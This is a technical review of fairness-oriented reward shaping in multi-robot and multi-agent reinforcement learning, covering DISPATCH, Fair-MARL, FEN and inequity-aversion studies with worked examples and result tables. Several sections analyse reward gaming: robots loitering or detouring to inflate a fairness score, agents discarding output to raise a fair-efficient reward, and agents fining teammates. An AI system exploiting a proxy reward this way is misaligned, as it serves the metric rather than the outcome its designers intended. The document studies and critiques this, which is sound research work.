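$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( r^{(i)}_{\text{explore}} + r^{(i)}_{\text{fair}} + r^{(i)}_{\text{progress}} + r^{(i)}_{\text{complete}} + r^{(i)}_{\text{collision}} \right)$$

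The discovery bonus pays for finding tasks early. It is not a potential difference, because the robot keeps the bonus whatever it does next, so the total depends on which tasks the team finds and when. The bonus can draw a robot away from its assigned task. How strongly it does so depends on a detail that the formula leaves open, namely whether a task is new to the team or only to the robot. In the second case, seven robots could collect up to 49 bonuses for seven tasks, and a robot would earn something by touring tasks that its teammates had already found. (The section on drone teams covers other bonuses for novelty.)

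The distance part of the fair-assignment term penalizes the robot for its remaining distance at every step, like the distance penalty in the corridor with a door, so it isn't potential-based shaping, although it looks similar. In DISPATCH a robot has no door to leave by, so the penalty accumulates for as long as the robot is away from its assigned task. This gives the robot a reason to hurry, but also a reason not to explore, wait for others or help a teammate. The distance is also measured in a straight line, so a robot behind a wall may have to accept a larger penalty for several steps while it goes around. The arrival bonus isn't a potential difference either, since the robot keeps it after leaving, but the robot can collect it only once.

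Progress pay is closer to a potential difference. Write W₀ for a task's workload at the start and W_end for what is left at the end. If the assigned robot does all the work on the task, its pay without discounting is

$$\kappa (W_0 - W_1) + \kappa (W_1 - W_2) + \dots = \kappa (W_0 - W_{\text{end}})$$

The terms in the middle cancel, so the progress rewards for a finished task always add up to κW₀. A fast robot receives this total in fewer, larger amounts than a slow one. The progress term therefore cannot change the ranking of policies that finish every task, but it does favour finishing a task over leaving it half done. Strict potential-based shaping would remove that preference, because setting the potential to zero at the end would add the missing κW_end. The designer wants tasks finished, so DISPATCH's version makes more sense here. With a discount factor below 1, earlier work also receives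 slightly more reward.

Restricting the progress reward to assigned tasks matters more. A robot earns no progress reward for working on a teammate's task, even if it is better suited to the task than the teammate.

The completion bonus, a goal term, and the rate of progress reward are the same for urgent and trivial tasks, so urgency affects the reward only through the teacher's choice of targets. Liu and colleagues describe a bonus given on completion, but their formula applies whenever the remaining workload is zero, which is also true at every later step. A literal implementation would keep giving the bonus for each finished task. If the episode ended when the last task was finished, a team of seven might then do best by finishing six tasks and never starting the seventh.

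Collision penalties are also goal terms, and a robot cannot recover the reward it loses to them. They conflict with the distance penalty whenever the safe choice is to wait or take a longer route.

### Obedience to a fair assignment

The second term, which Liu and colleagues call "fair assignment shaping", depends only on one robot's distance to one target. The fairness comes entirely from how the teacher chose the target, and the formula would be the same if the teacher had assigned tasks by lottery.

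In the two-robot example, suppose all four possible journeys are equally long and the two tasks have the same workload. A team then receives the same distance penalties, arrival bonuses and completion bonuses under either pairing, and, without discounting, the same progress rewards. Each team also receives the full reward for following its own teacher. The total reward therefore doesn't show which teacher was fairer, even though Jain's index for the two tasks' utilities is 0.69 under the first pairing and 0.99 under the second.

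Rewarding robots for following the assignment is a reasonable substitute for rewarding fairness as long as the assignment stays fair. During training, the program solves the assignment once per episode, using straight-line distances from the starting positions. If a wall or crowd then badly delays a robot, swapping tasks with a teammate might spread service more evenly across the tasks, but the reward would penalise both robots. After training, the program is no longer available, so each robot has to act on local observations and messages. It can follow the fair assignment only as far as it has learned to predict it.

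The alternative is to put fairness into the objective. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Lemlouma, 2026) weights each agent's gains according to its expected return, so training responds to how the agents fare. A parameter moves the objective from the plain total towards a more equal distribution. However, this method equalises returns between agents, whereas DISPATCH aims at fair service between tasks. In DISPATCH, one robot may travel far more than another without making the result less fair by the paper's measures, and Liu and colleagues leave fairness between robots to future work.

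### One episode with invented weights

Liu and colleagues describe the reward with symbols rather than numbers, so the weights in this example are invented. The discovery bonus starts at 2 and decays at a rate of 0.1 per step. Arrival adds 5 to the reward, a full workload adds 4, completion adds 10 and a collision subtracts 3.

A robot starts 1.5 units from its assigned task and moves 0.1 units per step. If it goes straight there, it finds the task on step 5, arrives on step 15, works for ten steps and finishes on step 25. In the second column of the table, the robot first spends ten steps searching at the same distance from its task. It finds another task on step 10 and its own on step 15, and finishes on step 35. In the third column, the robot goes straight to its task but works at half speed, so it also finishes on step 35. No robots collide in any of the three cases.

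| | Straight there | Search first | Slow worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Distance | −10.50 | −25.50 | −10.50 |
| Arrival | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Progress | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Completion | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Return without discounting | 9.71 | −5.32 | 9.71 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 6.60 | −8.37 | 5.69 |

The distance penalty is the only term that differs much between the columns. It never exceeds 1.5 in a single step, far less than the completion bonus of 10, but it is applied repeatedly, and its total grows roughly with the square of the starting distance. A robot that starts 3 units away instead of 1.5 would lose 43.5 on its way to the task, more than twice what it could gain from arrival, progress and completion together. Comparing only the sizes of the weights would therefore give the wrong idea of what drives the robot's behavior.

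The second and third robots finish at the same time, so whoever is waiting for the task sees no difference. With discounting, though, a ten-step delay before arrival lowers the robot's return by about 15 points, while the same delay after arrival lowers it by less than 1, so a robot has very little incentive to work fast once it has reached its task. The decay of the discovery bonus further reduces the reward of the searcher, which finds two tasks and earns slightly less for them than the first robot earns for one.

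Replacing the distance penalty with a potential would remove this imbalance. Without discounting, the potential −d_i adds 1.5 to all three returns, and searching then barely reduces the team's return. But the team would lose most of its incentive to hurry, so a designer who cares about speed would have to add a separate time penalty.

The collision penalty also affects robots unevenly. A robot 1.5 units from its task loses 4.5 in reward by waiting three steps for another robot to pass, but only 3 by colliding with it. A robot 0.1 units from its task loses only 0.3 by waiting. With these weights, robots far from their tasks are most likely to collide rather than wait, and a stronger penalty would be needed to stop them.

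*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026) deals with delays more directly, by aiming to minimise the time until the last task is finished. Its robots receive a single undiscounted reward at the end of the episode and none before it, to discourage choices that look good only in the short term. This reward treats the searcher and the slow worker alike, but it is hard to learn from because it comes so rarely.

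*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) gives the team a task's value when the task is finished, and reduces that value if the task is late. Every second, the team also loses 0.01 times the share of the mission's total value that is waiting for completion. A delay lowers the reward by the same amount whether the robot is still travelling or already working, and valuable tasks count for more in the reward itself. The reward also has deductions for poor coordination, such as choosing a task that doesn't suit the robot, but no term for distance to an assigned target.

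### Results for three to ten robots

Liu and colleagues tested EG-MARL with 3, 7 and 10 robots and compared it with three central assignment methods. In the first, a central controller carries out the Eisenberg–Gale assignment directly. The second, the Hungarian method, matches robots to tasks by efficiency, ignoring distance and urgency. The third, the min–max rule, keeps the longest journey as short as possible.

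Fairness was measured by how similar the ratio of utility to weight was across tasks, using Jain's index and the inverse of the coefficient of variation (1/CV). Higher values of either metric mean greater fairness.

| Robots | Method | Completion time | Total distance | 1/CV | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | EG-MARL | 2.86 | 4.42 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Central Eisenberg–Gale | 2.61 | 4.03 | 3.14 | 0.83 |
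| 3 | Hungarian | 3.49 | 4.03 | 3.39 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Min–max | 4.13 | 4.14 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| 7 | EG-MARL | 2.75 | 10.50 | 1.91 | 0.755 |
| 7 | Central Eisenberg–Gale | 3.03 | 10.01 | 1.91 | 0.758 |
| 7 | Hungarian | 6.65 | 10.13 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| 7 | Min–max | 7.07 | 9.92 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | EG-MARL | 2.73 | 16.50 | 1.76 | 0.734 |
| 10 | Central Eisenberg–Gale | 2.76 | 15.40 | 1.83 | 0.749 |
| 10 | Hungarian | 5.51 | 15.48 | 1.35 | 0.622 |
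| 10 | Min–max | 5.84 | 15.56 | 1.33 | 0.614 |

EG-MARL performed nearly as well as its teacher, a central controller that knew where the tasks were, even though EG-MARL's robots had to find them. With 7 and 10 robots, it was much faster and fairer than the other two rules. A second method in the paper has the robots explore together and solves the assignment for each batch of tasks they find. It was about as fair as EG-MARL, but it took more than twice as long and its robots travelled 1.7 to 2.5 times the distance.

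The two fairness measures carry the same information about any single episode, so they have to agree there, though Liu and colleagues treat their agreement as robust evidence. They can disagree only when averaged over episodes, which probably explains why, with three robots, the Hungarian method ranks first of the four by 1/CV but third by Jain's index. In the two-robot example, the fairer pairing raises Jain's index from 0.69 to 0.99 but 1/CV from 1.5 to 11. A few episodes with nearly equal service can therefore dominate an average of 1/CV, which makes Jain's index the safer measure here.

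The paper also reports regret, which is how far a team falls short of the best possible value of the teacher's objective. For EG-MARL this was 0.08 with 3 robots, 3.99 with 7 and 6.2 with 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger teams put efficient matching ahead of short journeys, which would explain why they finished so quickly. But the seven robots travelled only 0.49 units further in total than the central controller's. With a discount factor of 0.97 per unit of distance, that accounts for a regret of about 0.015 if the weights are close to 1. Most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as less efficient pairings. A team with less efficient pairings can still finish early, because completion time depends only on the last task, while the objective counts every task.

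Comparisons between team sizes are less reliable than those within one size. The researchers enlarged the map from 2.5 to 2.9 units a side to keep density constant, but it still rose from 0.48 to 1.19 robots per unit of area. They acknowledge that the test environments differed between team sizes. More crowding should cause more collisions, but the results don't include a collision count, so the effect of the safety term is unknown.

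Another test used five different robots in a simulated warehouse. The Eisenberg–Gale assignment reached a Jain's index of 0.745, against 0.613 for the Hungarian method, and took 5% longer. A central supervisor controlled these robots, so the result supports the choice of teacher but not the five-term reward.

### What happened when terms were missing

Liu and colleagues also trained seven robots on two variants of the reward. One has no discovery bonus. The other replaces the fair-assignment term with a penalty borrowed from a standard test environment. For each task, this penalty subtracts the distance to the nearest robot from the team's reward.

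| Reward | Completion time | Total distance | 1/CV | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 2.75 | 10.50 | 1.91 | 0.755 |
| No discovery bonus | 2.72 | 10.37 | 1.83 | 0.737 |
| Nearest-robot distance | 3.62 | 12.08 | 1.895 | 0.737 |

The terms' names poorly predict the effects of removing them. Removing the exploration term made the robots about 1% faster and reduced the distance they travelled by about 1%, but it lowered fairness, measured by 1/CV, by 4%. Removing the fairness term lowered 1/CV by less than 1%, but it raised completion time by 32% and distance by 15%. Jain's index fell equally in both cases.

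Liu and colleagues suggest that robots without a discovery bonus commit too early to the first tasks they find. This is plausible, since a robot that has seen only one task cannot know that a teammate would be better suited to it. But the observed drop of 0.08 in 1/CV is small enough to be chance. The paper's tables give one figure per method, with no spread, and its description of the experiments omits how many times the researchers trained each version. If 1/CV varied between episodes with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two independent averages over 100 episodes would have a standard error of 0.07, about as large as the drop. Variation between training runs would add to that error.

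The other variant changes several things at once. The arrival bonus is part of the fair-assignment term, so it was presumably removed along with the assigned target. The paper also describes the baseline as "reported without the workload–progress reward", which suggests that the robots in the last row received no progress reward either. Any of these changes could have made the team slower.

In the last row, robots trained without any fair assignment reached a Jain's index of 0.737, much closer to EG-MARL's 0.755 than to the Hungarian method's 0.64. The Eisenberg–Gale teacher may therefore have contributed much less to fairness than the comparison with the other assignment rules suggests. A cleaner test would keep all five reward terms and change only the rule that picks the targets, for example by training one team on Hungarian assignments and another on random ones. If the team trained with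 the Eisenberg–Gale teacher were still the fairest over several training runs, the difference could be attributed to the teacher.

Value function decomposition offers an alternative to retraining for finding out what a term does. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) had an agent learn a separate estimate of future reward for each term, and used these estimates to calculate how much each term influences the agent's decisions. The agent performed about as well as one that learns a single estimate. Applied to DISPATCH, the method could show whether the distance penalty outweighs the other terms in training, as it does with the invented weights.

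## Navigating robots rewarded for equal travel

*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-MARL, the framework on which Liu and colleagues built DISPATCH. Its reward includes a fairness term that scores how equal the robots' travel distances are, with the aim that no robot has to drive much further than the others. A robot can raise this score by driving further than it needs to.

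Aloor and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the peer-reviewed version in October 2024.

### The reward and the four training variants

Each episode places robots, obstacles and as many goals as robots at random on a flat map. Every robot has to reach a goal of its own, and any goal will do. A robot that arrives stays there until the episode ends, either because all the robots have arrived or because time has run out. At each step, robot i receives

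$$R_i = -d_i + \lambda \tanh(F - \tau_0) + \rho_i R_{\text{goal}} - \kappa_i C, \qquad F = \frac{\mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here d_i is the straight-line distance to the robot's assigned goal, R_goal is a one-time reward for reaching it, and C is the penalty for a collision. The switch ρ is 1 in a step with an arrival, κ is 1 in a step with a collision, and each is 0 otherwise.

The fairness score F is the mean μ of the distances all the robots have travelled since the episode began, divided by the standard deviation σ of those distances. Apart from a tiny ε that prevents division by zero, F is the inverse of the coefficient of variation (1/CV). A tanh function keeps the fairness reward between −λ and λ, and the reward is positive when F exceeds τ₀. Every robot receives this reward at every step.

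During training, a central program assigns the goals by one of three rules. The random rule assigns them once, at the start. The efficient rule minimises the total remaining distance, and the min–max rule minimises the longest remaining distance. Both recompute the assignment at every step from the robots' current positions, so they make no allowance for a robot that has already made a long detour, and only the fairness reward takes past travel into account.

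Aloor and colleagues trained three models without the fairness reward, one on each rule, and a fourth on the min–max rule with the fairness reward. Training always used three robots. The tests used teams of three to ten robots, which received no assignments or rewards.

### How much the fairness reward added

The table gives results over 100 test episodes. Fairness, time and distance are medians, and success is the average share of robots that reached a goal. Time is the fraction of the episode that passed before the last robot arrived.

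| Robots | Training | Fairness F | Success | Time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random | 1.84 | 87.7% | 0.68 | 4.42 |
| 3 | Efficient | 1.86 | 100.0% | 0.40 | 4.08 |
| 3 | Min–max | 2.11 | 100.0% | 0.40 | 4.06 |
| 3 | Min–max + fairness reward | 2.09 | 99.7% | 0.39 | 4.04 |
| 5 | Random | 1.50 | 86.0% | 0.85 | 6.67 |
| 5 | Efficient | 1.36 | 99.6% | 0.47 | 5.47 |
| 5 | Min–max | 1.58 | 99.8% | 0.46 | 5.81 |
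| 5 | Min–max + fairness reward | 1.71 | 99.8% | 0.43 | 5.60 |
| 7 | Random | 1.38 | 82.6% | 0.94 | 9.42 |
| 7 | Efficient | 1.16 | 98.3% | 0.59 | 7.40 |
| 7 | Min–max | 1.35 | 98.3% | 0.56 | 7.64 |
| 7 | Min–max + fairness reward | 1.40 | 99.1% | 0.53 | 8.12 |
| 10 | Random | 1.32 | 79.3% | 0.99 | 13.79 |
| 10 | Efficient | 1.05 | 94.0% | 0.77 | 10.04 |
| 10 | Min–max | 1.30 | 96.6% | 0.73 | 10.58 |
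| 10 | Min–max + fairness reward | 1.30 | 95.6% | 0.76 | 11.68 |

On average, the min–max rule with the fairness reward raised fairness by 21% and total distance by 7% compared with the efficient assignment. The change in distance trended upward with team size, from 1% less than the efficient assignment for teams of three robots to 16% more for teams of ten.

Most of the gain in fairness came from the assignment rule. Without the fairness reward, the min–max model was 17% fairer than the efficient one, with less than 4% more travel. Adding the fairness reward raised both F and distance by about another 3%. In an August talk, *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor (2024) described the improvement from this reward as modest.

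The two min–max models differ only in the fairness reward, so comparing them shows its effect at each team size. It made almost no difference with three robots, the team size used in training. With the reward, teams of five were 8% fairer and travelled 4% less, while teams of ten were no fairer, travelled 10% further and reached slightly fewer goals. The paper describes only one trained model per variant, so luck in training could explain some of these small differences. The "±5%" given with the 21% is the spread across the four team sizes, not across training runs.

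### Why wasted distance raises the score

Suppose three robots have goals 1, 2 and 3 units away. The table shows what happens to F if they drive further than necessary. The last column needs values for λ and τ₀, which the paper leaves as symbols. The project's code page, Jaroan's *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (Fair-MARL)*, gives an example command with λ = 1, τ₀ = 5 and a goal reward of 30. That command is for testing trained robots, and the training weights may have been different.

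| Behaviour | Distances | Total | F | Fairness reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go straight to their goals | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 2.45 | −0.99 |
| The first robot wanders 1 unit | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 4.95 | −0.05 |
| All three waste 1 unit | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 3.67 | −0.87 |
| Two robots wander to match the third | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | Limited only by ε | 1.00 |
| Each moves 0.1 units and stops | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | Limited only by ε | 1.00 |

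One robot's detour doubles the fairness score, although no robot travels a shorter distance. If all three robots travel the same extra distance, the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same, so F also rises. In the last row, the robots get the highest possible fairness reward without reaching any goals.

More generally, a little extra travel by a robot raises F whenever its distance so far is below

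$$\frac{\sum x_i^2}{\sum x_i} = \mu\,(1 + \text{CV}^2)$$

This limit comes from differentiating Jain's index, which always moves in the same direction as F. For distances of 1, 2 and 3, the limit is 14/6 = 2.33, so even the second robot, which has travelled the average distance, can raise the score by making a small detour. The limit is higher relative to the average when distances are less equal. It is 1.23 times the average at an F of 2.09, the median for three robots with the fairness reward, and 1.59 times at 1.30, the median for ten. In a team of ten with that median score, a robot that has already driven 1.5 times the average distance can therefore still raise the score by driving further, although each robot has less influence on the score than in a smaller team.

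### What it costs to arrive early

A robot that reaches its goal has to stay there, so the distance it has traveled stops growing while the others are still driving. Arriving early can therefore lower the fairness reward for the rest of the episode, although Aloor and colleagues write that the fairness metric "does not directly conflict with the goal reward".

If the three robots in the example each move 0.1 units per step, the first could reach its goal on step 10, or it could circle 0.1 units away and enter on step 20, when the second robot arrives. The third arrives on step 30 in either case. With the weights from the code page and a discount factor of 0.99, circling lowers the first robot's return by 0.9 through distance penalties and by 2.6 because the goal reward comes later. It also adds 21.1 in fairness rewards, for a net gain of almost 18.

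This calculation assumes that a parked robot keeps receiving the fairness reward. If its rewards stop on arrival, the robot still gains about 5 by circling, because it collects ten more steps of fairness reward before it parks.

### Loitering that nobody counted

The researchers also tested the models on maps with two walls as well as three obstacles. On these maps, they saw robots trained with the fairness reward "deliberately loiter to improve the fairness metric", moving around the goals when they had no easy goal to reach early on. They list this among the method's limitations and write that it happens often as teams grow. They report the loitering only as an observation, without saying how many robots loitered, for how long, or whether robots trained without the fairness reward did so too.

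The extra 10% of travel by ten robots would fit this explanation, but it could also come from detours around other robots. Robots may also loiter because they can't find a free goal. When a robot senses only occupied goals nearby, it slows down and searches, although the designers reduced this by letting it request the position of the nearest free goal. In an earlier version, robots that could see only the closest goal tended to loiter around it even if another robot was already there. Both problems are more likely in a crowd, with or without a fairness reward. Counting the steps that robots in both min–max models spend beside a free goal without entering it would help to separate the explanations.

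Completion time is a poor substitute for such a count because it depends on when the last robot arrives. A robot with a nearby goal can wander for a long time without affecting it. Seven robots trained with the fairness reward travelled 6% further than those trained without it, yet finished slightly sooner.

### A reward that depends on unseen distances

A robot observes its own position and velocity, the relative positions of the two nearest goals, and how close any robot is to occupying them. It also receives similar information about nearby robots, goals and obstacles. It does not observe how far it or the other robots have travelled since the start, although the fairness reward depends on these distances. Two situations can therefore look identical to a robot but bring different rewards. In the example, a detour by the robot that has travelled 1 unit raises F, while a detour by the robot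 that has travelled 3 units lowers it.

Memory would help a little, because a robot could use its past speeds to estimate the total distance it had driven. The training command on the code page selects RMAPPO, a version of MAPPO designed to remember earlier observations. The robot would still not know how far robots outside its range had driven. It might learn a habit that raises F on average, such as continuing to move while others are moving, but a habit learned in a team of three may work badly in a team of ten.

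A designer could add each robot's total distance traveled and the team average to its observations. The robots could then balance their travel more accurately, but they could also time their detours better, so this change alone would not prevent loitering.

### High fairness scores when robots fail

The paper describes one test with three robots in detail. The last column gives the standard deviation, which is the average distance per robot divided by F.

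| Training | Fairness F | Success | Total distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.50 | 66.7% | 10.81 | 0.55 |
| Efficient | 3.45 | 100% | 9.36 | 0.90 |
| Min–max | 4.81 | 100% | 9.96 | 0.69 |
| Min–max + fairness reward | 6.14 | 100% | 9.82 | 0.53 |

The randomly assigned model has the best fairness score, although one of its three robots never reached a goal. The standard deviation of its robots' distances was slightly larger than with the fairness reward, but it scored higher because its robots drove further. The random model also has the highest median fairness among teams of ten, with a success rate of only 79%.

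Robots can score high on fairness (F) while travelling wastefully, even when they complete the task. In another task, five robots had to form a line. The min–max model without the fairness reward scored 1.70, against 1.34 for the efficient model, but travelled more than twice as far (13.16 units instead of 6.12). The fairness reward does not always add to the waste. When ten robots had to form a circle, adding it to the min–max rule raised F from 1.03 to 1.16 and cut total distance from 10.64 to 6.37.

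Total distance can be just as misleading on its own. Three robots trained by FEN (described in the next section) travelled only 1.52 units, but just 10% of them reached a goal.

An automatic fairness test can also miss teams whose members all do equally badly. In *FairTest*, Wang and Xie (2026) built a program that searches for unfair episodes by a trained team. It varies episodes it has already run, giving priority to those likely to be unfair, and on average it found 221% more failures than the strongest competing method. It counts an episode as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards falls to a threshold or below, whether or not the team completed its task. In one of the test environments, three predators chase a prey, and each loses reward in proportion to its distance from the prey. If two stay close and the third lags behind, their totals might be −10, −10 and −30, which gives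 an index of 0.76. Three predators that never get near the prey and lose 100 each would get an index of 1, the maximum.

### Tuning the weights or changing the measure

Aloor and colleagues suggest tuning the proportions of the reward so that robots have enough incentive to reach their goals. In the circling-robot example, loitering is no longer advantageous once λ falls below about 0.17, but this change also removes five-sixths of the incentive to choose goals fairly. As with the corridor bonus, the designer would have to recalculate the limit on λ for every new map.

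Later work has not settled whether tuning is enough. DISPATCH has no term for equal travel. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) cites Fair-MARL as earlier work, but its reward for training aircraft has no fairness term.

Training can also adjust the weight automatically. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) set a minimum for Jain's index and raised the fairness penalty whenever the team fell short of it. Three agents had to resuscitate a patient in a simulated hospital. With a minimum of 0.85, the index averaged 0.93 and the team succeeded in 86% of episodes. Fixed penalty weights of 10 and 30 gave indices of only 0.43 and 0.47, with success rates of 87% and 90%. With a minimum of 0.75, however, the paper reports an average index of 0.67 but also that the team met the minimum in 99% of test episodes,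 and these figures cannot both be right under the paper's definitions.

Ekpo and colleagues calculated the index from completed tasks, not movement, so an agent could not improve it by wandering. This choice matters more for preventing loitering than the automatic weight does. If the same method used Fair-MARL's travel distances, it would keep raising λ until the robots drove equally far, which they could do by taking detours.

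A designer could also calculate F only for robots that have finished. Robots that never arrive would then get no reward for travelling equally far, but the fairness term could discourage the remaining robots from finishing. Suppose two robots have finished after 2 and 2.2 units, which gives an F of 21, and the third needs 4 units to reach its goal. If it finishes, F falls to 3. A single finished robot would even get a perfect score, because one distance has no spread. Giving the fairness reward only after every robot has finished avoids these problems, but it still encourages detours, since final distances of 2, 2 and 3 score better than 1, 2 and 3.

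To remove the incentive for detours, the designer has to change what the term measures, for example by replacing the distance travelled with the length of the shortest route from each robot's start to the goal it reached. The first four rows of the example would then all have an F of 2.45, and robots could improve the score only by choosing different goals. This measure ignores delays caused by other robots. Asano, Yonetani and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, aim to equalise those delays, and have each robot estimate whether it should advance or stay still to let others pass. Three robots that drive straight to their goals have no delay, so a detour by one of them would make the delays less equal.

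Another option is to score the distances themselves instead of their ratio. *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao) trains agents on a welfare function that combines their outcomes. In the generalised Gini version, every agent has a positive weight, and worse-off agents have larger weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the longest, middle and shortest journeys, distances of 1, 2 and 3 give a penalty of 2.33. The first robot's detour raises the penalty to 2.50, and one extra unit of travel by every robot raises it to 3.33. If the robots could instead choose goals that each required 2.2 units of travel, the penalty would fall to 2.20, even though total travel would rise by 10%.

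## Agents that share scarce resources and are rewarded for fairness

Each robot in Fair-MARL had its own goal. When several agents instead need the same resource, some have to hold back so that others can use it, and the resource may sit idle during each handover. Sharing it more fairly can therefore reduce total output.

### A reward for full and equal use

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN (Fair-Efficient Network) for agents that share something limited, such as processor time or network bandwidth. An agent's utility u_i is the average reward per time step it has collected since the episode began, and ū is the average utility of all agents. FEN combines output and fairness by division:

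$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + \left| u_i/\bar u - 1 \right|}$$

The constant c is the largest reward an agent can collect in one step, so the numerator measures how fully the group uses the resource. The denominator grows as the agent's utility moves further above or below the average. Jiang and Lu set ε, which prevents division by zero, to 0.1.

If all agents maximise this reward over an endless episode, they provably use the resource fully and share it equally. The proof assumes that other agents can take whatever one agent gives up. To see how much the result depends on this assumption, suppose two agents have utilities of 4 and 2, and c is 10.

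| Utilities | Average | Deviation from average | Reward to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 3 | 33% | 0.69 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

If the first agent throws away half of what it collects, total output falls by a third, but the reward to both agents nearly triples. The reward rises with every bit the agent discards, so gradual learning can lead to utilities of 2 and 2. Even utilities of 0.7 each would give a slightly higher reward than 4 and 2. Equal sharing gives the highest reward, but it is possible only if the second agent can use what the first leaves. If the second agent is too slow or too far away to collect more than 2, the first maximizes the reward by wasting the difference. The reward for 4 and 2 exceeds the reward for 2 and 2 only when ε is above 2/3, and a larger ε also weakens the incentive to share.

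In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) criticise FEN for implicitly assuming that agents have equal access to resources, which may not be true in practice.

### Why one policy was not enough

An agent next to the resource should take it if the agent has collected less than the others and leave it if the agent has collected more. The best action in the same place therefore depends on what the other agents have collected, and Jiang and Lu argue that a single policy struggles to learn this.

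FEN splits the task between a controller and four sub-policies. Every 25 or 50 steps, depending on the game, the controller chooses which sub-policy acts next. The first sub-policy learns to maximise ordinary reward. Each of the other three is rewarded for reaching situations where the controller is likely to choose it, and for varying its actions. This pushes the three towards distinct behaviours. Only the controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. After training, the controller mostly chose the first sub-policy when its agent was below average and the others when the agent was above average.

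In the first test, four agents shared one resource on a 5 × 5 grid, and each agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it occupied the resource. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last two columns show the share of time the worst-off and best-off agents held the resource.

| Method | Resource in use | CV | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent maximises its own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
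| All maximise the average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| All maximise the worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| FEN's reward with a single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Resource use was 6 percentage points lower with FEN than with selfish agents, but every agent got a share. The single policy trained on the same reward was nearly as fair, but its best-off agent did no better than FEN's worst-off agent.

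The gap was wider in a second game, in which ten agents of different sizes and speeds chased targets and grew larger and faster with each one they caught. Selfish agents caught 791 targets, between 1 and 202 each. With FEN, agents caught 830, between 79 and 94 each. With the single policy, they caught 251, between 23 and 26 each, yet the CV of 0.06 was the same as FEN's. The selfish agents caught three times as many targets as agents with the single policy, but the fair-efficient reward is about half as high for a selfish agent, if each agent's deviation from the average equals its group's CV.

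FEN's total is probably higher in this game because agents' growth is capped. An agent reaches its maximum size and speed after 22 to 28 catches, so spreading the catches produces more fully grown hunters. Fairness also helped output in the third game, where five agents each made a different part of a product and surplus parts were useless. FEN's agents completed 48 products, and no other method completed more than 23. Only the first game therefore tests what FEN does when fairness lowers total output.

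In the hunting game, each of FEN's fairness sub-policies kept the agent in a different corner, away from the targets. Fair-MARL's robots loitered similarly, but in the hunting game teammates could catch what an idle agent left. When Jiang and Lu replaced these sub-policies with random movement, the total catch hardly changed, but the worst-off agent's catch fell from 79 to 66.

Other researchers got poorer results from FEN. In the hunting game, Zimmer's team found that FEN learned a worse policy than their own method in both total and equality, and they suggest that its good CV may result from low output. When FEN controlled traffic lights at nine junctions in their tests, waiting times were more equal than with random lights, but total waiting time was the longest of any method and training diverged. Low output would also fit FEN's low success rate in Fair-MARL's navigation test.

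### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used fairness terms to raise total output. They adapted a model from economics in which people dislike both having less than others and having more:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

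The first deduction models envy, and the second models guilt. Rewards rarely arrive at the same moment for every agent, so the comparison used running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each agent could see everyone's total. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Five agents played two games in which eating an apple earned a reward of 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a field some distance away. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, but each agent does better if another does it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back where none are left, so agents that eat too quickly ruin the field. In both games, an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

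In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two members clean regularly, and they collected far more than groups of ordinary agents. An agent whose reward is reduced for having more than others can quickly shrink that deduction by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, since fining a teammate does not make cleaning more rewarding.

The results were reversed in Harvest. Guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. A single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that ate too much. But each fine destroyed reward worth 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe the losses as huge. This policy would look much better measured by apples eaten than by total reward.

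Delaying the envy or guilt signal removed the benefits in both games. This suggests that the terms helped mainly by giving agents an early signal about behaviour that would reduce everyone's reward later. They served as guidance terms, but they were not potential-based and could change the best policy. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it.

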